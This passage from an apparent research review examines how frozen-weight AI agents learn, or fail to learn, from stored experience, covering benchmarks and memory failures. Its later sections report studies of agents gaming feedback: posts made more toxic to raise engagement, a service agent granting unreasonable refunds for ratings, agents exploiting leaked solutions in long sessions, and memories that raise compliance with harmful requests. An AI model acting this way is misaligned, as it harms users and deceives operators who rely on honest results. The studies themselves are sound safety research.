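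The length of the series matters too. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) criticises averages over short runs and recommends plotting performance late in a long run. An agent that gains nothing on its first 20 tasks and 0.30 on the next 20 has the same average gain, 0.15, as one that gains 0.15 throughout, but a company planning to run its agent for a year would prefer the first.

### Results for newer models

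The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still listed only its original twelve systems in late November 2026, so evidence on newer models has to come from other sources. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) tested existing memory methods with Claude Opus 4.8. The average normalised gain was 0.042 for ACE, 0.103 for Mem0 and 0.125 for DoT. Nearly all of the gains came from two series, software repairs and sales forecasts. On software repairs, the three methods gained between 0.23 and 0.50. On the other four series, the gains were close to zero, and several were negative.

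The two papers each ran their own versions of the methods, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 learns worse than earlier models. They do suggest that a better model doesn't automatically make a memory method work. A more elaborate method can help. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reports that its system, RIKA, achieved aggregate gains of 0.20 and 0.24 over a stateless baseline on two models. The intervals for these gains leave out the uncertainty in the baseline score, so they make the gains look more precise than they are.

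Epoch AI's test based on *Earthborne Rangers* provides the best evidence on the strongest recent models. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how the test has changed since July. An agent normally plays ten games, taking notes, and its score is the better of its last two, out of a maximum of 21 objectives. As a baseline, Epoch gives the same model only two games and tells it to score as high as it can straight away.

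When an outside firm audited the test in July, the models' gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models achieved two to three more. Epoch attributes the improvement to better notes. This is good evidence that some agents with fixed weights now learn from practice at an unfamiliar task, so the July report's conclusion that they don't is out of date.

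How much they learn is less certain. The harness summarises the context when it fills up, and for some models the timing of the summary changed the score by one to three objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice. The baseline also allows two games, so it already includes some learning.

GPT-6 Astra's score jumped because it learned to exploit a card that lets players avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch's best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game rather than whether a player could find one trick. But if a company's agent finds a legitimate shortcut, that might be the most valuable thing it learns.

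Epoch also gave the agents an expert's strategy guide. In July this added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more specific guide helped more. An agent that does badly even with good notes has trouble using them, so writing better notes would not be enough.

### Recurring puzzles and priced feedback

Models have become very good at learning within a single task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to figure out how an unfamiliar game works. That score doesn't show whether a model keeps the skill when it plays a similar game weeks later. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests this with simpler puzzles from the same family.

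Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The agent sees an input grid and must produce the output grid. Each wrong answer or demonstration of the rule uses one point. The agent can give eight wrong answers and request eight demonstrations, so its budget is 16 points. If it solves the puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer, it has used 4/16, or 25%. If it never solves the puzzle, it uses 100%.

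The main test in Continual-ARC has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, in short bursts with gaps of about thirty puzzles between them, and always with a new input. An agent therefore can't reuse a stored answer, but if it has stored the rule, it can solve later puzzles that use it without working the rule out again. This fixes a weakness of the banking study, in which a stored solution could still be correct.

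As a baseline, the researchers wipe the agent's memory before each puzzle. They then compare its saving with the most that any memory could save:

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Here U₀ is the average budget used without memory, U is the amount used with it, and U* is the amount an agent with perfect memory would use, since it would need budget only for the first puzzle of each rule. Suppose U₀ is 40%. One puzzle in eight is the first of its rule, so if all puzzles use the same amount without memory, U* is one eighth of U₀, or 5%. An agent that uses 26% has saved 14 of a possible 35 percentage points, so L is 14/35, or 0.4.

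After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent's notes as well and give it two tests. One has new inputs for the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 rules that it has never met. On both, the score is the share of the memoryless agent's spending that the experienced agent saves:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Going from 40% to 30% saves a quarter. Like normalised gain, S can make a small change look large. Lenton and colleagues point out that going from 2% to 1% saves half, while going from 100% to 90% saves only a tenth.

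The separate test on new rules is the benchmark's most useful feature, because it distinguishes remembering a rule from getting better at finding rules. These are the savings for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash:

| What carries over | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the harness keeps by default | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
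| Only the demonstrations already bought | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Harness notes, with instructions to keep a program per rule | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Programs that separate software saves and runs | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Default memory produced no saving for Qwen. GLM's saving averaged 0.25 over three runs but was only 0.12 in the run reported alongside the other methods. Both models did worse with the full harness than with a simple program that replays old demonstrations without learning any rule. GLM's memory would have looked like a modest success if it had been compared only with the memoryless agent.

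The share of the budget spent also matters, because GLM solved nearly every puzzle and its success rate had little room to improve. With perfect memory, GLM would have spent nothing once it had met every rule, but it still spent 13.6% of the budget on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% without memory.

Lenton and colleagues traced the failures to particular steps. GLM failed at retrieval, as described earlier, and seldom received the right rule. They also ran GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, in three public harnesses, and none measurably reduced spending by default. One harness kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which Luna never did. Another loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. None of the three harnesses kept the demonstrations it had paid for.

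Asking Luna to store anything that might help raised the saving to 0.42 in one harness and had no clear effect in the other two. Telling it to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it worked much better, with savings between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. So the harnesses could store and reuse a lesson, but Luna had not worked out from the task description what was worth storing. The instructions alone didn't help Qwen, which saved 0.34 only when GLM wrote its notes and both models had the instructions.

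No agent with fixed weights saved a measurable amount on new rules. Only one method clearly did, and it changed Qwen's weights. The rules are all built from one library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle have noted the common parts and reused them. Xu and colleagues predict that note-keeping agents will struggle with new combinations of this kind.

These failures may not generalise. Most runs used fairly small models on the easiest set of puzzles, in a single fixed order. Lenton and colleagues also disclose that the harness used for most of the experiments failed to load some of its built-in skills. However, the test was easier than ordinary work in two ways. Every puzzle carried a label identifying its rule, whereas a customer returning a mug doesn't say that the "bundle refund" rule applies. Programs also suit these puzzles unusually well, because the agent can check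 them against demonstrations before relying on them.

### Completion on realistic work

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, has more realistic tasks but is a weaker test of learning. It contains 120 projects from 89 professional roles, and each project has five levels, making 600 levels in total. In one project, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips. The five levels are to list the fixes missing from the team's processor design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, prepare the result for a security review and write a list of known faults for customers. Each level draws on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass a level to reach the next.

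Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of levels with one submission per level and 47.7% with feedback and a second submission. The median rise was 5.3 percentage points, but Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points and one system got slightly worse. The feedback gave the category of the mistake but not the answer, so an agent that improved had to work out for itself part of what went wrong.

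But completion can't isolate learning, because there is no run in which the same system starts each project without its earlier experience. Pass rates across levels can't replace that comparison. With two submissions, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of projects and all five in 8.3%. An agent that got no better or worse, with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level, would show a similar drop, completing all five 9.5% of the time (0.625⁵).

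Looking only at the levels an agent reached doesn't solve the problem. Opus 5 passed the five levels in 103, 68, 47, 40 and 28 projects, which is 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the projects that reached each level. The later levels have longer checklists, which should lower the rate, but only projects that suited Opus 5 reached them, which should raise it. Learning could also be raising the later rates, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

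A second submission without feedback would separate the effect of the feedback from that of another try. It would also show how much grading errors contribute. The grader is a language-model agent that agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but a level has about 27 items on average and the tested agent must satisfy all of them. If every disagreement were an independent error that failed a correct item, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, so the disagreements can't all be errors of this kind, but some submissions may have failed once and passed the second time because of the grader.

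*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges the main gap and describes the comparison that would fill it, which resets the harness before each project and keeps everything else the same. The benchmark also lets a tester compare an agent that starts at level 4, with the necessary files already prepared, to one that worked through the first three levels itself. Both would have the same materials, so any advantage for the second agent would come from what it remembered.

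The choice of harness also makes a large difference. Six models ran in both harnesses, and with two submissions they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The gap is about twice the median rise from feedback. Hermes-Agent may retain experience better, or it may be better at running tools and handling files. Separating these explanations would require a stateless run in each harness.

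### Controlling what can carry over

An agent may show no gain because it failed to learn or because the earlier tasks held nothing useful for the later ones. This ambiguity arises in the banking study by Tablan and colleagues, where lessons from one task showed no sign of helping with another.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of task sequence. In a controlled sequence, later tasks can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from earlier ones, while a naive sequence doesn't guarantee this. For the refund agent, a controlled sequence might be the cushions, the mugs and then the teapot set, and a naive one might be the cushions, a lost parcel and a gift card that won't scan. If a memory helps in the controlled sequence but not in the naive one, it is probably carrying over the intended lesson. If it helps equally in both, the cause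 may be something more general, such as a reminder to check the order first.

Shu and colleagues compared memory designs on coding, online research and language reasoning. The naive sequences did little to distinguish good designs from bad ones, while the controlled ones showed clearer differences. Two memory systems with similar scores on other benchmarks made of unrelated tasks may therefore differ a great deal when there is something to reuse. However, controlled sequences show what an agent can do when a useful lesson is certain to exist, which may rarely be the case in real work.

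*ContinualSkillBench* also builds in reuse, with 100 linked tasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses machine-learning research projects as tasks and separately measures whether earlier work improves an agent's starting point, its choice of experiments and its final result. A note from earlier work could give an agent a better starting point but still narrow its later search.

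### Comparing the designs

The main designs support different conclusions about a frozen agent:

| Benchmark | Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Same system, wiped between tasks | Whether experience helps within a domain and after a change | Whether old skills survive, and what happens after hundreds of tasks |
| *Earthborne Rangers* | Ten games against two | Whether practice improves play at one complex game | Whether anything carries over to another game |
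| Continual-ARC | Same system, wiped between puzzles | Remembered rules, separately from skill at new ones | Whether agents would recognise recurring problems without labels |
| Continual Learning Exam | One submission against two | How well agents handle connected professional work | How much they owe to earlier work |
| AgentCL | Sequences with and without planned reuse | Whether a memory carries over a known lesson | How often such lessons arise in practice |

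Continual Learning Bench found that frozen agents made clear gains, while Continual-ARC found almost none from default memory. Much of the difference may come from what the agents carried forward. The best system in Continual Learning Bench could see its whole history. In Continual-ARC, each puzzle started a new conversation, and the agent could see only what it had chosen to write down from earlier ones. The instructions to save programs closed much of that gap for the stronger models, so those models seem to have had more trouble writing and retrieving lessons than applying them.

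The evidence that agents learn lessons that transfer to new problems is weaker. *Earthborne Rangers* shows improvement at a game the agent has already played, and most of the gains in Continual Learning Bench come from discovering facts about one database, codebase or market. Those gains are useful if the agent will keep working with the same one, but they don't show that it would learn the next database any faster. The clearest test of that kind of improvement is Continual-ARC's new rules, on which the frozen agents had no measurable success.

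## When accumulated experience makes an agent worse

Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on parts of Continual Learning Bench with some memory methods than with no memory. Losses that small may be noise, but experience can also make an agent worse, because a feedback loop can spread mistakes as easily as corrections.

### A note that seems to confirm itself

Suppose the refund agent saved nothing on Monday and drew its first lesson from the mugs. The customer paid $18 for two and got $9 back for one, so the agent saves the note "for one item from a set, refund half the price paid". On Wednesday another customer returns one of three cushions from a $90 set. The agent finds the note and proposes refunding $45 instead of $30. The supervisor is busy, sees that the proposal cites a rule, and approves it. The customer has no reason to complain about getting $15 too much, and the harness saves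 the case as a success.

On Thursday the agent's search returns the note along with a case that appears to support it. After a month there may be four such cases, none of which would exist without the note. A count of successes doesn't show that the cases depend on the note. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) scores a stored item as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of outcomes that support it and f the number that conflict with it. Four approvals give the note a score of 5/6, or 0.83, the same score it would get if four people had each worked out the refund from the receipt. The system retires an item when its score falls below 0.3, which would take 11 rejections after those four approvals. To avoid such delays, it also retires items that have mostly failed in recent use.

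The feedback loop here is closed, but each pass makes the error harder to remove. Claude's wrong note about the map in *Pokémon Red* persisted similarly until dreaming corrected it. An agent in Continual Learning Bench returned to a sales forecast it had already learned was too high.

Evidence from outside the loop can break the cycle, for example if a supervisor works out the refund before seeing the agent's proposal. Provenance, a record of where each item came from, lets the harness discount approvals that followed from the note itself. An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed mistake can last, though it also removes good notes unless someone renews them. Once someone notices the mistake, they can delete the note.

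Deleting the note may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. In an experiment in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left a conclusion the agent had drawn from the old version. The agent then answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. Removing the conclusion as well raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the outdated conclusion, not the extra text, had lowered accuracy. The longer the researchers waited before checking the memory, the more conclusions the agent had drawn from the error, and the less it helped to correct the original fact.

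### Copying past mistakes

Stored cases can spread errors even if the agent never turns them into a rule. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that retrieved similar past cases before each task. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 cases and then worked through at least 1,200 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. The researchers varied which of its own cases the agent could add:

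| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output, right or wrong. To see how much the errors mattered, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced its own predicted paths with correct ones. The agent with corrected cases did better than the one that saved everything, and its lead grew during the run. Kwon and colleagues had seen models copy bad attempts within a single context. An agent with a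 memory can also save each copy as an example for later tasks.

The scores in the last row depend on knowing the correct answers, a practice Huang and colleagues had criticised in studies of self-correction. The third row, which uses a fallible judge, is closer to ordinary use. The health-records agent did far better with this judge than with none, but the driving agent still did worse than if it had saved nothing.

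### Facts that go out of date

A record that was correct when it was made can also become harmful. If the shop starts giving store credit instead of refunds for items from sets, Monday's approved $30 refund will still match every new return of this kind, but it will be the wrong example to follow.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested what happens when the right answer reverses. Each of their 50 runs had 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. The agent had to choose a tool for each kind of task and could find out only from the result whether it had chosen well. During the first phase its old choices kept working, and during the second they mostly did. In the third phase the hidden rule reversed, and in the fourth it changed back. These are the success rates during the reversal:

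| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Keeps every record | 0.210 |
| Keeps only the latest success for each kind of task | 0.210 |
| Clears itself after a detected failure | 0.796 |
| Retires records that new evidence contradicts (TEPA) | 0.950 |

TEPA gives each record a key for its subject and a value for its claim. Two records conflict when they have the same key but different values. When enough new evidence goes against a record, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary searches ignore. TEPA scored 0.950, failing about two of the 40 tasks, mostly before it had enough evidence to archive the old record. Without archiving, its score fell to 0.211. Saving the latest success didn't help because the agent kept choosing the old tool and so had no new success to save.

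The test shows what these memory rules lead to, but not how easily outdated records mislead a language model, because simple deterministic programs made all the choices. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also derive a condition under which memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns an outdated record, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the records that are still correct. The agent does worse with its memory than without it if

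ξη > b

If the refund agent finds the old policy for 60% of set returns and follows it half the time, the old policy makes 30% of those decisions wrong. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make up for this.

Language models can follow outdated records even when their context also contains the current fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when its context held the current fact and an unrelated one. When an older version of the fact replaced the unrelated one, Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly and Qwen3 answered 65, although the prompt explained which version was newer. In one question, the "current" fact was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "outdated" one named the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The models' training may therefore have made the older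 record more convincing, though training alone caused no wrong answers.

TEPA's results were more mixed outside the reversal test. On single-fact questions answered by DeepSeek-v4-Flash, TEPA scored 0.890 and a memory that kept every record scored 0.583, but simply replacing old facts with new ones also scored 0.890. On questions that required several facts, TEPA scored 0.040 and keeping every record scored 0.080. In a test with changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than an agent with no memory. TEPA also depends on correct keys, and its score in the reversal test fell from 0.950 to 0.777 when 20% of them were wrong.

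### What summaries leave out

A summary can drop a detail that a later task turns out to need. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. If C is the summarising procedure, there can be two different histories H₁ and H₂ with

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

The summary "the customer returned one cushion from a set of three" might describe a $90 set or a $120 set. The right refund is $30 for the first and $40 for the second, but the agent can't tell from the summary which applies.

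Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters. Claude could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about the original facts, so they concluded that summarising had destroyed 60% of the facts. The true loss was almost certainly larger, because a summary with only about 1.5 characters per original fact couldn't have held 800 separate measurements, which is 40% of the 2,000.

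Claude admitted that it didn't know the other 12 answers. Losses were harder to notice in a second test, which hid 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. One was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. Claude repeatedly summarised the conversation and continued working. It retained 91% of the decisions after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. It replaced the missing ones with ordinary defaults and showed no sign of doubt.

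Ordinary conversations may lose less information when summarised than dense lists of measurements do. In *LANTERN* (2026), a model summarised the first half of each of 94 conversations, and about 63% of 1,894 facts remained recoverable. But according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), summaries tend to drop instructions about how the agent should work and what it must not do, perhaps because the model writes down mainly what it needs to continue the task. Current benchmarks rarely reveal this loss because the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, whereas a supervisor's instructions may not be in any file.

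Keeping everything avoids these losses but creates others. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over simulated histories of 50 sessions. The table shows results for four of them. "Lost" is the share of facts missing from the memory at the end, and "outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old version.

| Memory | Lost, GPT-4o-mini | Lost, GPT-6 Luna | Outdated, GPT-4o-mini | Outdated, GPT-6 Luna |
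|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the raw history | 0% | 0% | 57% | 54% |
| Notes that the model manages | 76% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| Summary | 88% | 56% | 56% | 13% |
| Repeated consolidation | 88% | 97% | 19% | 4% |

The stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, did far better when it managed its own notes, but little better when it relied on a search of the raw history, because the search often failed to return the current version. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes only the stages it performs. It may not fix even those. With repeated consolidation, GPT-6 Luna nearly always gave the latest version of a changed fact but lost almost everything else. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts this way, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%.

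Changing models can damage an agent's memory too. When Haiku 4.5 was replaced at session 30, the consolidated memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in a run without the change. Search-based memories lost almost nothing. Letta's claim that learned context outlasts the weights therefore depends on whether the new model rewrites what the old one saved.

### Sessions that never reset

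People often give an agent one task after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects the agent's work. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and runs each one both in a fresh session and as part of a long one. The long sessions contain either up to 20 tasks using a simulated phone's email, calendar and contacts, or up to 40 repairs to the same software project.

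On average, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its score in fresh sessions and GPT-5.4 within 0.3, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. But the share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of nine comparisons. On software repairs, GPT-5.4's average score fell by 0.2 points, while the share it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6.

An average can hide this because the same number of failures may be spread across more tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest averages 50% and solves 50% of tasks in all three runs. An agent with an even chance on every task also averages 50%, but solves only 12.5% in all three. A supervisor of the first agent could learn which refunds to check, while a supervisor of the second would have to check them all.

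All three models did less work in long sessions, cutting their output by 20% to 60%. On the phone tasks, the reduction began with the second task, well before the context filled. Some of the reduction was useful, since an agent that knows a software project can skip files it has already read. But agents also reused old shortcuts. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then used it in later tasks without checking for more. Runs with scripts like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. The comparison doesn't prove that the scripts caused the difference, because harder tasks may have led to different scripts.

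Agents did worse with a larger context window. With a million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower on software repairs than it did in fresh sessions, and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower. Shrinking the window to 32,000 tokens also hurt performance on the phone tasks, because the agents had to summarise constantly. Keeping the full history worked better in Continual Learning Bench, but its tasks build on one another, whereas Froger and colleagues used ordinary tasks that an agent can solve separately.

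### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Feedback can also mislead an agent by measuring something other than what its operator wants. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues called one form of this in-context reward hacking. They described an agent that writes social media posts to attract engagement. It looks back at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The harm comes from repeatedly acting on feedback in the context, while the model's weights stay fixed. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy had a similar cause, but there the feedback changed the weights.

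If the harness retrieves only the posts that attracted the most engagement, a model that merely copies its examples will produce more posts like them. This can happen even though Kwon and colleagues found that scores in the context had little effect on what models did, because the harness has already selected the posts by engagement.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw a simulated customer-service agent become less safe as it accumulated experience. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The score was based on only ten test requests, but the logs record the refund that set off the change.

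Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, the agent had received good feedback for reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing. It then gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with the history and zero without it. The comparison without the history is a strong control, but the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so the 71.8% doesn't show how often real work would produce such a history.

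Long sessions also give an agent more chances to find and reuse a loophole. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake had left the correct software repairs in the project's hidden history. Agents in long sessions found these repairs and were solving every task by the third. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

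### Experience and refusals

Experience with only harmless tasks can still make an agent more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. When the models used a fixed memory of past procedures, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three safety tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

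To rule out an effect of longer prompts, the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that succeeded, this time with ReasoningBank as the memory:

| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
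| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Prompt length therefore explains very little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of it to the content of the experience, which has many examples of completing tasks and almost none of refusing. Retrieving more examples made the agents less safe. They also examined requests that an agent had handled safely before gaining experience but not afterwards. In 18% to 39% of these cases on household tasks, and at most 17% on browser tasks, the experience had only corrected the format of the agent's commands. In those cases the agent seems to have become more capable rather than less cautious, though the result is just as harmful.

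Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent drew lessons from three rounds of software repairs, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. They did not control for the length of the added text, so this effect is less certain than the smaller ones in the table.

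In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding examples of refusals to the memory largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. A simpler remedy is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. In tests by Shao and colleagues, this raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut the rate of unsafe responses in the 40 shortcut cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates were still far worse than with no memory.

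Stronger models aren't reliably safer in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to follow the harmful shortcuts and GPT-5 the least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful browser actions before and after it gained experience, but its rate still rose. These studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether newer models resist the effect.

### When forgetting helps

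Deleting bad records can improve an agent if there is a way to identify them. Xiong and colleagues tried removing cases that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged the results against correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes removed useful cases. Removing cases that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It shrank the memories by well over half and usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, whichever way of judging had been used to select the cases.

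Hostile text can also affect later sessions if an agent saves it to memory, as Wu, Ding and colleagues point out in *Forget to Improve* (2026). Their system, CURATOR, deals with useless, outdated and suspicious records through a single score:

ρ = (V − λH)/b

Here V is a record's expected usefulness, H its expected harm, λ the weight given to harm, and b the record's size. A record counts as more harmful if it is too specific to a different kind of task or comes from a doubtful source. With λ = 1, a 4-kilobyte transcript with a usefulness of 6 and a harm of 1 scores 1.25. A 0.1-kilobyte rule with a usefulness of 3 and no harm scores 30, so the system would keep the rule first. In tests with small models, CURATOR kept 37% of the stored material and reached 97% of the accuracy of an agent that kept everything. It also did better on questions where outdated or hostile records had caused wrong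 answers.

Forgetting can also make an agent worse. *AMBER* (2026) compares an agent that rewrites its memory with one that only adds to it. Five steps after the environment rejected an action, the rewritten memory still mentioned the rejection in only 0.8% of runs. The agent that rewrote its memory repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agent that only added. Adding records works well here because records of rejections stay true, unlike the facts in the reversal test.

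Deleting an old value also makes it harder to undo a mistaken update. Suppose a manager enters the wrong refund policy and later tells the agent to ignore it, without repeating the old one. *MoM* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a memory that kept earlier values restored the right one every time and a memory that deleted them never did. TEPA's archive is a compromise because the agent stops using the old record but an operator can still restore it.

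An operator can also empty the whole memory. Because the weights are frozen, this returns the model to its original behaviour, which is an advantage of what Xu and colleagues call the frozen novice problem. But emptying the memory won't remove a faulty script that the agent left in another folder, or recover the extra $15 from the customer who returned the cushion.

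## What updating the weights adds

An agent with frozen weights can use a lesson only when it finds the right note and applies it. An online weight update, which trains the model on the agent's recent experience while it is in use, could make the lesson available every time. It might also help with problems that no note covers. Xu and colleagues, who regard stored notes as memos rather than memory, support this second possibility with a theorem.

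### How many examples a memory needs

Suppose the shop runs 20 promotions, customers can combine any two of them, and a house rule determines the refund for each combination. With k promotions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 promotions give 190. The refund agent has stored the correct treatment of n pairs. Xu and colleagues assume that it always gets a stored pair right. On pairs it has never seen, they assume that the frozen model's accuracy is at most ᾱ, whatever examples the harness puts in its context. If N is the number of pairs, accuracy over all of them is at most

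n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

If the target is 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the shop will tolerate, solving for n gives

n ≥ ((1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)) · k(k − 1)/2

With ᾱ = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the fraction is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Since 0.75 × 190 = 142.5, the agent needs to store 143 of the 190 pairs. With 142, it would get at most 142 + 48 × 0.6 = 170.8 pairs right on average, just short of the 171 needed for 90%. With forty promotions, it would need to store 585 pairs, about four times as many.

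A trained learner may need far fewer. If the house rule belongs to a family of rules with complexity d (a standard measure of how flexible the family is), a suitable learner needs a number of examples on the order of

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

where β is the accepted risk that learning fails. The number of promotions doesn't appear in this formula. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with arithmetic. The concepts are numbers, and combining a and b gives the remainder of ab + c after division by a prime p, where c is unknown. Say p is 101 and combining 7 with 12 gives 90. Since 7 × 12 = 84, c must be 6, and a learner that knows the form of the rule can now combine any pair.

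The cap ᾱ carries the argument. For 20 promotions and a target of 90%, the requirement changes with it as follows:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs (ᾱ) | Stored pairs needed, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 163 |
| 0.60 | 143 |
| 0.80 | 95 |
| 0.88 | 32 |
| 0.90 or more | No lower bound |

The bound disappears once the frozen model reaches the target on unseen pairs, which could easily happen in the arithmetic example. A model that can run code could work out c from one case, save "c = 6" as a note and compute every other pair. Xu and colleagues accept that better prompts, better retrieval and rules in the context can all raise ᾱ. They also show that information theory guarantees a cap on ᾱ only under extra conditions, such as when the possible rules differ on a substantial share of pairs. Without such conditions, any cap has to be measured.

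The bound for the trained learner also has a weakness, because it assumes that a suitable learner exists. The learner in the arithmetic example already knows the form of the rule and needs only one number. Training a language model on a few cases might not find the house rule. And if the 190 treatments followed no pattern, training would have to cover most of them too. The theorem therefore supports training only for rules that are regular enough for training to find but too unfamiliar for the model to infer from its context. It can't be used to estimate how much of an agent's work involves such rules.

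### Context and training on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, is the most direct comparison so far. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments. The agent repaired one software project, managed files through simulated apps, took measurements in the simulated laboratory of ScienceWorld, and fixed faulty queries to one database. It made 16 attempts at each task, which the researchers scored before it learned from them. It then practised the same task again after learning from those attempts, but the practice did not count towards the results. Every version of the agent was given the tasks in the same five orders.

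Some versions kept the weights fixed and put complete past attempts in the context, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best of these kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when the space ran out.

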